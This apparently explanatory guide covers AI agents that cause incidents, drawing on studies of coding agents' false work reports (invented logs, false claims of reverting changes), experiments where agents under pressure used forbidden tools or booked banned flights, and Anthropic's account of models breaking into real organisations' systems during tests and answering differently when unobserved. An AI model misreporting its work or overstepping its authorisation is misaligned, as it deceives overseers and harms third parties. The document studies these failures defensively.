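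An agent should promise an update only if it can send one. If it ends its turn at 10:45, it can't send an update at 11:05 unless a timer in the harness restarts it. Otherwise, it has to keep running and watch the restore. If it can do neither, it should say "I can't send updates unless someone prompts me" and tell the responder where to check the restore's progress.

### How often agents misreport their work

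Inaccurate reports are common even in routine programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the sessions that produced them. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

The researchers used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. In each case, a user challenged the agent, which then admitted that the claim was wrong or unfounded.

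| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally. The user's next attempt hung |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A code checker's output showed that it had examined 236 files. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found an error |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for the silence in an audio program without isolating it from the others |
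| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said that a proposed change already included its fix. The change had gone into the main program more than an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims are of more than one kind. In many cases, the agent had done real work and run real checks but reported more than they showed. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had examined the previous version, which was still running. The new build had not started. A responder who trusted that report during an outage would have stopped working on the outage too early.

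Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of three turns and 5.57 minutes. These times exclude the time spent waiting for the user's next message, so the real delays were longer.

The sessions were ordinary programming work from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the 37% figure is only a rough guide to what agents write during incidents. It may be too low even for these sessions, because the researchers counted a claim as unfaithful only if the surviving records could show that it was.

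*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger collection of 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting was involved in 22.58% of them. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although objections of all kinds became less frequent.

The share of objections that concern false reports can grow while the number of false reports falls. Suppose developers object 100 times in every 1,000 messages, and 20 of those objections concern a false report. If objections fall to 60 and the share rises to 25%, the number of false reports falls to 15. The mix of tools also changed over the period. Command-line agents, which developers tend to supervise less closely, had a higher share of inaccurate reports (26.66%) than agents built into code editors (20.36%), and they made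 up more of the later sessions. Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant. The study suggests that honest reporting has improved more slowly than coding. It is weaker evidence that agents have become less honest.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward AI models for confidently announcing that the work is finished, because developers find it harder to measure during training whether a report about code is true than whether the code works. They did not test this explanation.

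Agents in this collection rarely corrected themselves. Among the 1,504 episodes that visibly ended in a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% and without prompting in 2.99%. The method favours cases where the developer objected, because an agent that admitted the problem before anyone complained would usually not appear in the data. The two studies also don't confirm each other independently, because Yang and colleagues took their reports from one of the two sets of logs that Tang and colleagues used, and found their admitted cases through that team's annotations.

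### False reports in serious failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked at more damaging cases. They searched 16,586 public issues, the bug reports and complaints that users file on GitHub, covering 13 AI coding tools and models. They confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use and rated 326 of them high or critical. Three of their categories concern what the agent told the user:

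| Category | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The agent says it did or investigated something, with no evidence that it did | 86 |
| Fabricated evidence | The agent also produces false proof, such as an invented log | 53 |
| False assurance | The agent confidently presents unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 |

One failure can fall into several categories, so the total of 189 may overstate the number of failures with a false report. The researchers call the first category "deception", but they use the word to describe the output and make no claim about the model's intentions.

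In one complaint from September 2025, a developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding new code without changing anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. In the same session, the agent added a library without checking that it would run on that service, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback. The developer reported losing several hours.

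Falsely reporting that a change was reverted can do more harm than the change itself. A responder who believes the report will rule out the configuration file and look for the cause elsewhere. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that tools link an agent's claims to the commands it ran, file comparisons and system checks. In this case the agent had also misreported the file comparison, so the harness should attach the actual output instead of the model's description.

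As Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, public complaints overrepresent severe failures, since a user whose agent promptly reports and restores a deleted file has little reason to file an issue. The collection shows that agents have given false accounts of repairs when users badly needed accurate information, but its figures don't establish that 60% of all agent failures are severe or that agents make unsupported claims in 16% of them.

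A second program can catch many such claims before anyone relies on them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the session. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers simply asked the model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct.

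The program can't detect whether the record itself is misleading, as with the mislabelled configuration file in the earlier example. Checking also takes time, so a first report shouldn't wait for it. The check makes more sense before a message that would lead people to stop working on the incident, such as "the incident is resolved".

### Claims, estimates and corrections

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent reporting success should say which version it means, under what conditions it ran its checks, which record backs the claim up, and what it has not yet verified. For the deleted bookings, "all bookings restored" would not meet this standard. The agent could instead report, "I compared the live database with the 09:59 copy at 11:41, and 1,950 of the 2,000 bookings were back. The other 50 are for cars that someone else has since booked. I have not checked whether any customers rebooked."

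A range is useful when the agent can't determine the exact number but can bound it. Suppose the script deletes records in batches of 100, and its log shows 20 finished batches and one that started but never reported finishing. The agent should write "between 2,000 and 2,100" rather than a single figure, because the last batch may have deleted up to 100 more records.

An agent that reports a probability should give evidence for it that the reader can judge. "Eleven of the last 12 test restores worked" is better than "I am 92% confident", because an engineer can see how small the sample is and ask whether today's database is larger than the ones tested. If the agent has no such record, it can say "probably" and name the check that would settle the question. A bare percentage is weak evidence just after a failure, since the agent may have been equally confident when it ran the deletion.

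The estimate only has to be precise enough for the decision. In the earlier calculation, restarting one copy of a service was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 9%, while restoring an old backup over live data needed 99%. An estimate of 50% to 80% is precise enough to decide both cases.

Agents should be most careful when estimating recovery times, because people make plans around them. If a rental company is told "20 minutes", it may ask customers to wait at the desk instead of writing out contracts by hand. Even GitHub's engineers were wrong by hours in their 2018 estimate, and an agent that has just started an unfamiliar repair has less information to base an estimate on.

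But the company can't plan if the agent refuses to give any time. The agent can give an estimate for a stage it has measured and say what the estimate leaves out. If a backup started loading at 10:42 and 40% has loaded after eight minutes, loading should take about 20 minutes in total. The agent can then write: "The backup should finish loading at about 11:02. I have no estimate for the merge, so the bookings will probably be missing until well after that." The earliest possible time is often enough for a company to decide whether to switch to paper.

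Some early statements will turn out to be wrong, and the agent should correct them openly. Yang and colleagues recommend that a correction name the claim it replaces, keep whatever was right, and state what remains to be done. For example, an agent might write, "Correction to my 10:44 message: I deleted 2,140 bookings, not 2,000. The other 140 are for vans, which are in a separate table. The 09:59 backup includes them, but I have not yet added them to the merge." If the agent silently edited the first message instead, anyone who had already read it would still believe the count was 2,000.

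The agent also has to correct the wrong figure everywhere it appears. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were 10. It had also written the wrong number into a status file, so it had to correct the file and deliver the new version. During an incident, the wrong figure might be in the shared document, a draft for customers and a sub-agent's instructions.

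### Admissions, explanations and apologies

In a case reported in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reports that he came back to a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes from 2023, and that nobody could restore them. Claude also mentioned an incorrect citation it had found while checking the pages.

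The agent had admitted the deletion without prompting, as a first report should. But it was wrong about whether recovery was possible, as Replit's agent had been in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026), Baude's files later came back through Dropbox, an online storage service. The agent could have written "I can't find a copy on this computer; please check any backup or online storage you use," which would have been accurate and pointed him towards the files.

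The headline in Tom's Hardware quotes an apology in which the agent says it deleted the files "through my own carelessness". That sentence combines an admission with an explanation. The command history can confirm the deletion but not the carelessness, just as Railway's logs could not confirm that the PocketOS agent had guessed.

An agent can usually replace an explanation such as "I was careless" with a fact about its actions. Futurism reports that a developer, Nick Davidov, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted nearly two decades of family photos. The agent said that its script had run a delete command on a folder it took to be separate and empty, when the folder was the existing photo collection. A developer can check the command and the folder's name against a log, which could also show whether the agent listed the folder's contents before deleting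 it. If it did not, saying so would be more useful than saying it was careless, because a developer can respond by making that check compulsory.

Explanations are even less reliable when they describe intentions. In another complaint collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent rewrote part of a program that the user had told it not to change. When the program crashed, the agent explained the crash with a false history of code changes. It later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." Anyone can compare the false history with the real one, but we can't tell from either statement whether the model was trying to shift the blame or was producing a plausible story both times.

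An admission can also be factually wrong. Yang and colleagues took 395 claims that agents had conceded were wrong and checked each against the session's records. For 56 of them, the records could not establish what had happened. If a user writes "you deleted the invoices too, didn't you?", the agent should check before it answers, because a false yes sends the responders to repair something that isn't broken.

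A short apology does no harm after the agent has reported the facts. But the agent shouldn't promise that the failure will never happen again, because it won't remember the promise in a new session. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would protect the user better.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) tested whether training can make admissions more reliable. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its main answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, since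 the model often confessed without this training.

The method suits recovery because a harness could automatically request a confession after any destructive command, regardless of what is in the main report. But the model can only confess to what it has noticed. The coding agents that Wang and colleagues tested overlooked most of their earlier failures, so if asked to confess, they would probably have sincerely reported that nothing was wrong.

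### Alarm, self-reproach and excess detail

An agent can also slow people down by overstating its mistake. "Catastrophic" could describe 20 missing records or two million, so a responder still has to ask for the number. Exaggerated guilt can also mislead people. An engineer who took the PocketOS agent's confession literally might have searched the company's code for damage from commands the agent never ran. In a status message, one plain sentence about what the agent did is enough to own the mistake.

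Agents seem to apologize most at length to angry users, although these users' messages often contain useful evidence. Yang and colleagues classified 40.28% of users' messages in disputes over false reports as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. One user complained that a program was still broken after a fresh build and named the saved session that failed. The best reply to a message like that is to test that session and report the result.

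An overly cautious report can also mislead. If the log shows that the agent deleted 2,000 bookings, "I cannot be certain whether any data was affected" is as misleading as a denial. Yang and colleagues warn that penalising only false claims in training would encourage agents to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a help label in seven places when one of the seven was missing. A good correction would keep the claim about the six completed labels and identify the missing one. If the agent withdrew the whole claim, somebody would have to check all seven places again. Yang and colleagues propose testing agents with three reports of the same work (overstated, accurate and too cautious) and giving full marks for reporting only to the accurate one.

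A first message should also leave out whatever the reader doesn't need yet. The incorrect citation in Baude's notes was a legitimate finding, but it didn't belong in a message about deleted files. Full logs, rejected theories and the agent's step-by-step reasoning belong in the shared record, which the message should link to. Later updates need only cover what has changed. Even when nothing has, an update such as "No change since 11:05; the merge is still running; next update at 11:35" is useful because the engineers don't have to stop and ask.

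An agent should send immediate alerts only for errors that meet one of the triggers for escalation, such as damage to other people's data. If it sent an urgent message for every error, people would soon stop reading them. An agent that misnames a temporary file and corrects it a second later can mention the error in its final report or leave it recorded only in the trace.

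## Pressure to reverse the failure quickly

An agent that reports a failure will often get the reply "just undo it". An article in ACM Queue describes how people whose work depends on a service get involved during an outage, either to help or to find out how to change their plans. At a car rental company, the owner, the desk staff and a customer with a flight to catch might all ask for the old database back within minutes, and most of them can't see what a hasty restore would destroy.

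The agent's training is a second source of pressure. Developers mostly reward agents for finishing tasks, so an agent may try one repair after another even when nobody is hurrying it. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, draw a similar distinction between pressure from the wording of a prompt and pressure that builds up as the permitted ways of completing a task run out. They define the second kind as a feature of the agent's situation, not a psychological state. Pressure from people and pressure from training need different remedies, because a clear reply may satisfy an anxious manager but won't stop an agent from attempting more repairs on its own.

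### When to check first

Suppose a check would show whether a proposed reversal is the right one. Let p be the chance that the reversal is wrong, H the added harm if it is, c the harm per minute of waiting, and t the minutes the check takes. The agent should check first if

p × H > c × t

The left side is the expected harm from skipping the check, and the right side is the harm that builds up while the check runs.

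| | Restoring a database | Rolling back a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per minute of waiting (c) | €200 | €200 |
| Length of the check (t) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that the reversal is wrong (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Added harm if it is wrong (H) | €100,000 | €2,000 |
| p × H | €10,000 | €200 |
| c × t | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Decision | Check first | Reverse now |
| Longest check worth making | 50 minutes | 1 minute |

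The rule assumes the check would catch the mistake. If it catches only a fraction q of mistakes, the left side becomes q × p × H. The five-minute check before the restore is still worthwhile if it catches more than 10% of mistakes. A five-minute check before the rollback would cost more than it saves, even if it caught every mistake. The agent should still confirm which server it is on, because that takes about two seconds and costs less than €7.

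The rule also assumes that a correct reversal ends the harm and that the check does no damage. If the reversal is wrong, someone has to find another repair, which takes the same work whether or not the agent checked.

The harm per minute may change during the check. *Dear researchers* (2026) says incident response is hard partly because systems are rarely "fully down" and the level of degradation can change very quickly. Suppose the harm is €200 in the first minute and doubles every minute. A five-minute check then costs €6,200, which is less than the €10,000 it could save, so the restore should still wait. A six-minute check costs €12,600, which is more than it could save. When harm is growing, the agent should add up the expected harm over the whole check instead of multiplying the current rate by the number of minutes.

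Reducing the harm per minute makes more checks worthwhile. If pausing a faulty job cuts the harm from €200 to €20 per minute, the five-minute check costs €100 instead of €1,000, and even the rollback is worth checking first. The agent should therefore apply a safe mitigation before debating the reversal.

None of these numbers will be exact. The agent is an especially poor judge of p, since it has just misjudged the same system. A company can help by estimating c and H for each service in advance and counting how many of its past restores went wrong. Rough figures are often enough. In the example, the agent could skip the check before the restore only if p were below 1%, and it should check before the rollback only if p were above 50%.

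The rule also helps the agent tell which messages should affect its decision. If someone writes "There are 40 people at the desk," the agent should revise its estimate of c. "Fix this now or we'll replace you" gives it no information about whether the backup is complete.

### The case for speed

Checking before a rollback can easily do more harm than skipping the check. Suppose a company carries out 100 configuration rollbacks like the one in the table. Five-minute checks on all of them would cost a total of €100,000 in longer outages and prevent ten mistakes worth €20,000 in total, a net loss of €80,000. The agent's context may never mention the people who bear that loss, even though it includes a full record of the agent's last mistake.

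Delay also makes some failures harder to fix, such as overloads, and others far more expensive, such as Knight Capital's. If errors begin right after an agent changes one setting, changing it back is probably also the fastest way to test whether that setting was the cause.

Experienced engineers make this trade-off too. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) used chat transcripts, logs and interviews to reconstruct how eight engineers at an online marketplace handled an outage during a busy shopping period. A 2020 summary of the thesis, also titled *Trade-offs under pressure*, identifies the company as Etsy and the date as 4 December 2014.

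At 1:06 pm, people began reporting that the homepage was showing everyone the same generic items instead of personal recommendations. By 1:19, the engineers were discussing whether to switch off the homepage's sidebar, although they didn't yet know the cause. At 1:36, they traced the problem to a blog post that linked to a closed shop, and took the post down. Shortly after 2:00, they turned the sidebar back on without its blog section. They left that section off overnight so they could fix the code without hurrying.

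Nearly everything the engineers did was aimed at stabilising the site rather than restoring it fully. Allspaw found that they relied more on review by colleagues than on automated testing. They usually sought their colleagues' agreement before changing the live site, and twice they released a change without waiting for the automated tests to finish.

The engineers saved time by replacing a slow check with a quick one, which is sensible when a change is easy to reverse. But this was a single outage that put a homepage at risk, not customers' records, so it can't show that skipping tests is generally safe. An agent working alone also can't ask a colleague, and asking itself again in the same session is a poor substitute.

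### Continuing with a plan after conditions change

Pilots sometimes continue towards their destination when it would be safer to turn back, which researchers call plan continuation bias. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Operations* reports that accident investigations frequently find pilots who flew on despite signs of worsening weather. It describes the desire to reach the destination as internally induced pressure, which resembles an agent's drive to finish its task.

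Seeing the warning signs may not be enough to make a pilot turn back. In one study from the review, pilots continued into deteriorating weather even when they made better use of the cues. In another, pilots who had flown by sight into weather that required instruments had the lowest scores on a test of judgement. Accident investigations overrepresent flights on which continuing ended badly, so they don't show how often it does.

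An agent might discover halfway through a restore that the backup is a third of the expected size. If it decided beforehand to stop when a backup is too small, it doesn't have to make that decision while a manager is asking how much longer the restore will take.

### Experiments on agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested what agents do when the permitted method keeps failing and people demand a result. Each agent had two tools for its task. The instructions allowed one and explicitly forbade the other, describing the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, from increasingly senior people, about matters such as a deadline, a financial loss or the agent's possible replacement. All the tools were simulated.

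| Model | Used the forbidden tool with no pressure | Used it by full pressure | Used it by full pressure when it had a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

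When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" in more than 99% of cases, so they knew the rule. The last column matters for recovery because dangerous commands often have reassuring names, such as "restore" or "sync".

The increase overstates the effect of the messages alone. An agent had up to 12 turns without pressure and up to 156 by the end of the full sequence, so it had many more chances to commit a violation. Many of the violations did come immediately after a new message, which suggests the messages also had an effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

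Performance targets can have a similar effect without threats. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models on tasks where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them meet a target. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% and were at least 25% for most models. Some models later judged their own conduct unethical. A target such as "restore service within 15 minutes" could give an agent the same incentive to break rules.

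Jiang and Tang studied how agents behave as permitted options run out. In one task, a user had to reach Tokyo by 9:00 and a rule forbade air travel. The agent searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". In the same situation without the urgent wording, it refused and explained why.

Across the tasks, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while its success at reaching the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of rules followed fell from 0.692 to 0.468. When GPT-4o was asked to criticise its own plan before acting, its share under high pressure was slightly lower, at 0.529. Separating the planning part of the agent from the urgent messages and failed attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share from 0.468 to 0.558, but raised GPT-4o's by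 only 0.016.

The high-pressure tasks also put the goal in direct conflict with the rules, so these results don't isolate the effect of urgency. The consequences existed only in text, and the models are old. Still, self-criticism failed, which is a reason to look for a check outside the agent's own reasoning.

A more recent study found that urgency itself had little effect. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents tasks that required them to establish certain facts before acting, such as confirming that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it. They tested ten combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the agents' attempts came before they had all the required evidence. Once they had it, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations.

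In a separate test on three of the combinations, adding a general statement of urgency had no clear effect. Each comparison covered only 42 or 43 cases, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, and one urgent sentence is much milder than the messages in *PropensityBench*. Still, these agents often acted too early when nobody was pressing them, which suggests that removing the angry user wouldn't solve the problem.

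Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half of the cases. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect. The agents acted less often when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. With two of the three models, actions fell from 23 to 6 out of 43. The claim may have drawn the agents' attention to the missing record. If a manager writes "I've already checked the backup", an agent can treat the message as a reminder to do its own check, as long as that is quick.

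Pressure may also increase near the end of a task. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) reports that agents close to their final submission showed a recognisable state in their internal activity, and that this state made them more likely to finish with requirements unmet. Stating the requirements clearly and linking them to specific actions reduced the problem. The paper doesn't present this state as a complete explanation, since earlier planning mistakes or missing evidence can also make an agent stop too soon.

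The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes a related pattern inside Claude, which researchers label "desperate". It became active when the model had used much of its computing budget, and led it to work more efficiently. In other cases, the same pattern led it to use workarounds, such as changing the tests for code that was impossible to write. The pattern can therefore arise even when nobody is impatient.

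### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to find hidden information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Although these were offensive exercises rather than recoveries, two of them show what can happen when an agent's task becomes impossible and it has no way to stop.

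In one test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because of an error in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for ways to complete the task. It entered an outside organisation's system, changed settings there and read one person's private information. In its recorded reasoning, it never questioned whether it had permission.

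A working exit might have prevented this, and Anthropic's experiments with a second model, an internal research model, give that idea some support. That model lost its target because the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, reached the real internet, decided that the internet was a simulated copy, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system.

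Anthropic later reran parts of this session with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. In reruns that started when the model found its target down, it used the command within four turns every time. In reruns that started later, when it was debating whether its surroundings were real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. This option seems to work better when the agent encounters it early. The equivalent for incident recovery is a command that stops the agent's work and hands the incident to a person. The company should test that command before anyone needs it.

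The assessment also found that while the research model was debating whether the internet was real, it treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system. A fresh instance of the same model, which saw each piece of evidence separately, put the figure at 66%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model favoured interpretations that allowed it to continue. Part of the gap may exist because the first instance had been told that it had no internet access and the fresh one had not. Either way, the gap is a reason to show a fresh instance the evidence, without the first agent's theory, before a risky reversal.

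Instructions also became less effective as the model kept working. In reruns of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A warning against overwriting live data may therefore have little effect if it appears an hour before the restore. The harness can repeat the warning just before the restore command runs or, better, block the command until someone approves it.

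Asking specific questions about permission also helped. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic stopped the session and asked whether the model was authorised to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of cases. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover it.

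Anthropic found no single cause in training for the reluctance to stop, but it does connect the two. It had built some training tasks that were impossible for legitimate reasons and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these out of the released version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. That version was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Users' preference for an agent that doesn't stop to ask may therefore be harmful during incidents.

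Reruns let researchers change one part of a session and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Reruns can also correct a misleading impression from a single run. In the original session, the research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, called this a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, about half of the runs would stop within 120 actions. If its decisions depend heavily on earlier ones, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

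The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions. Other AI models graded most of the results, and in the longer reruns a Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses. The reruns also began partway through a session, with the model's earlier conduct still in its context. In the exit experiment, Anthropic added both a way to stop and a promise that stopping would bring no penalty, so the result can't show which of them mattered. It also can't show that an agent under pressure to restore a company's database would choose to stop.

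### When someone says "just undo it"

The agent should state the risk once, offer something safe that it can do immediately, and say how long the check will take. In the earlier example of the 2,000 deleted bookings, suppose the rental company's manager demands at 10:50 that the agent put the old database back. The agent could reply:

> I advise against restoring the 09:59 backup over the live database because it would erase about 1,500 bookings customers have made since 10:00. The emails to customers without a booking are on hold, and the desks should be able to look up the missing bookings in a separate copy from about 11:02. If you still want the full restore, I need five minutes first to save the current database and confirm that the copy is complete. Shall I do that, or prepare to merge the missing bookings instead?

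If the manager now chooses the full restore, the decision is informed, as the original demand was not, because the manager has seen what would be lost. The agent should record the decision, save the copy and carry out the restore. It shouldn't repeat the warning in different words, work slowly in the hope that the manager will reconsider, or quietly do the merge instead. It should raise the matter again only if it learns something new. For example, if the copy fails, the agent should tell the manager, who agreed to the restore on the understanding that it could be reversed.

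The person must also have the authority to decide. This manager can accept a loss of the company's own bookings. If the database serves several rental companies, as PocketOS's did, one of them can't accept the loss for the others, and the agent has to pass the decision to whoever runs the shared system. Rank can matter here, but making an urgent request doesn't give someone authority. Maguire and Nash (2024) note in *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines* that senior managers actively take part in trade-off decisions during significant incidents, such as when a company may lose customers' data. An executive's message may be a legitimate decision as well as a source of pressure, so the agent should find out which decisions that executive can make.

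An agent should refuse some recovery steps even when the right person has made an informed decision to take them. Suppose a hospital administrator wants the agent to restore last night's database over the live one, which would erase today's medication orders and might lead nurses to give some patients a second dose. The agent should tell the administrator that it won't run the restore and why, and alert the clinician or engineer responsible for the system. It can keep working on a separate copy that lets staff see both sets of orders. It shouldn't lock the administrator out or pretend that the restore has failed, because other people need an accurate account of what the agent has and hasn't done.

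## The postmortem when an agent is both cause and witness

Once service and data are restored, engineers write a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its SRE handbook, defines this as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up actions to prevent a repeat. Google's teams decide in advance which incidents require one, and these commonly include any loss of data. An agent that caused the incident is also its main witness. The harness may have recorded every step the agent took, but the agent's explanation of those steps may be plausible but made up.

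### How a blameless postmortem works

Google's later workbook also has a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which describes an accident in which automation did the damage. Google was retiring a rack of machines outside its own data centres. The automation erased the rack's disks but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again to find out why. This time the list of machines to erase was empty, because the first run had already erased them. A bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that kind worldwide. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, so few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

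A postmortem of this accident would give the impact in numbers, followed by a timeline, the contributing causes and a list of actions. The causes include the bug, the lack of a limit on how many machines the automation could take at once, and a process that was unsafe to run twice. Google wants each action to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can verify, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines disappears. It gives "make humans less error-prone" as an example of a bad action, and "tell the agent to be more careful" has the same defect.

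A blameless postmortem assumes that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide facts. An engineer afraid of losing their job might not mention running the automation a second time, even if the accident can't be explained without that fact.

Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* gives another reason not to look for a culprit. He argues that serious accidents need several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own, so no single "root cause" exists. At PocketOS, for example, the agent's wrong guess destroyed the data only because the token, the API and the backups were also badly set up.

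Cook also warns about hindsight bias, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. Dekker's *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* proposes that investigators reconstruct how the situation looked to the people in it as events unfolded. A reviewer who knows that an agent deleted a production database will quickly spot the word "production" in line 212 of a file, but the agent read that line among hundreds of others, with nothing to mark it as important.

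### Whether postmortems prevent repeats

Google says it is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures. It is more specific about what followed the disk accident. Three years later, a similar failure took a number of the same kind of machines out of service, and Google reports that the actions from the first postmortem greatly reduced how far and how fast the second failure spread.

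Counting incidents won't show whether postmortems work. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) points out that a growing company has more users, products and engineers, so more incidents can be a sign of success. Suppose a company grows from 100 services with 40 incidents a year to 200 services with 50. The count has risen by a quarter, but incidents per service have fallen from 0.4 to 0.25. Even that improvement might come from better hardware rather than postmortems. A fair test would compare similar teams with and without postmortems, and Google offers no such comparison.

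*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and that runs on AI models. Automatic checks had missed all 22 at first. For 15 of them, Wu assessed both the checks in place beforehand and those added afterwards. The earlier checks could not have fully caught any of the 15, but the added ones would at least largely prevent the same kind of failure in 13 cases.

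The second figure is an estimate of what the new checks can do, not a count of repeats they prevented. Wu also graded the defences without independent reviewers. Claude helped with the grading, after helping to build the system and write the postmortems.

Cook doubts that such fixes achieve much. He argues that an identical accident is already very unlikely, because a system's hidden flaws keep changing, and that each new safeguard adds complexity. But some of Wu's failures recurred. Developers added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic tool made the same omission in eight others. Agents may be especially prone to repeats, since many copies of one model run at once and a lesson from one session doesn't reach the rest.

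### What "blameless" means for an agent

Training can teach an agent to hide mistakes if it rewards work that merely looks successful, even though the agent has no career to protect. Anthropic found a hint of this when it investigated the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems. It paused copies of Claude Mythos 5's session and asked the model whether its actions might be doing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. A person who feared blame would show the same pattern, but the effect is modest and doesn't explain why the model answered differently.

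The people around the agent have careers to protect. An engineer who created a token with too many permissions may find it convenient to write that the AI went rogue, and the agent is in no position to object. The agent's self-reproach can also draw attention away from the engineer's mistake. Google advises against phrases such as "careless ignorance" in a postmortem, and that advice also applies to an agent writing "I was careless".

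Many engineers would therefore concentrate on permissions, backups and interfaces. In the words of Google's handbook, "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". A token with narrower permissions or a separate backup would have limited PocketOS's loss whichever model was running, and would also protect the company from a tired employee's mistakes.

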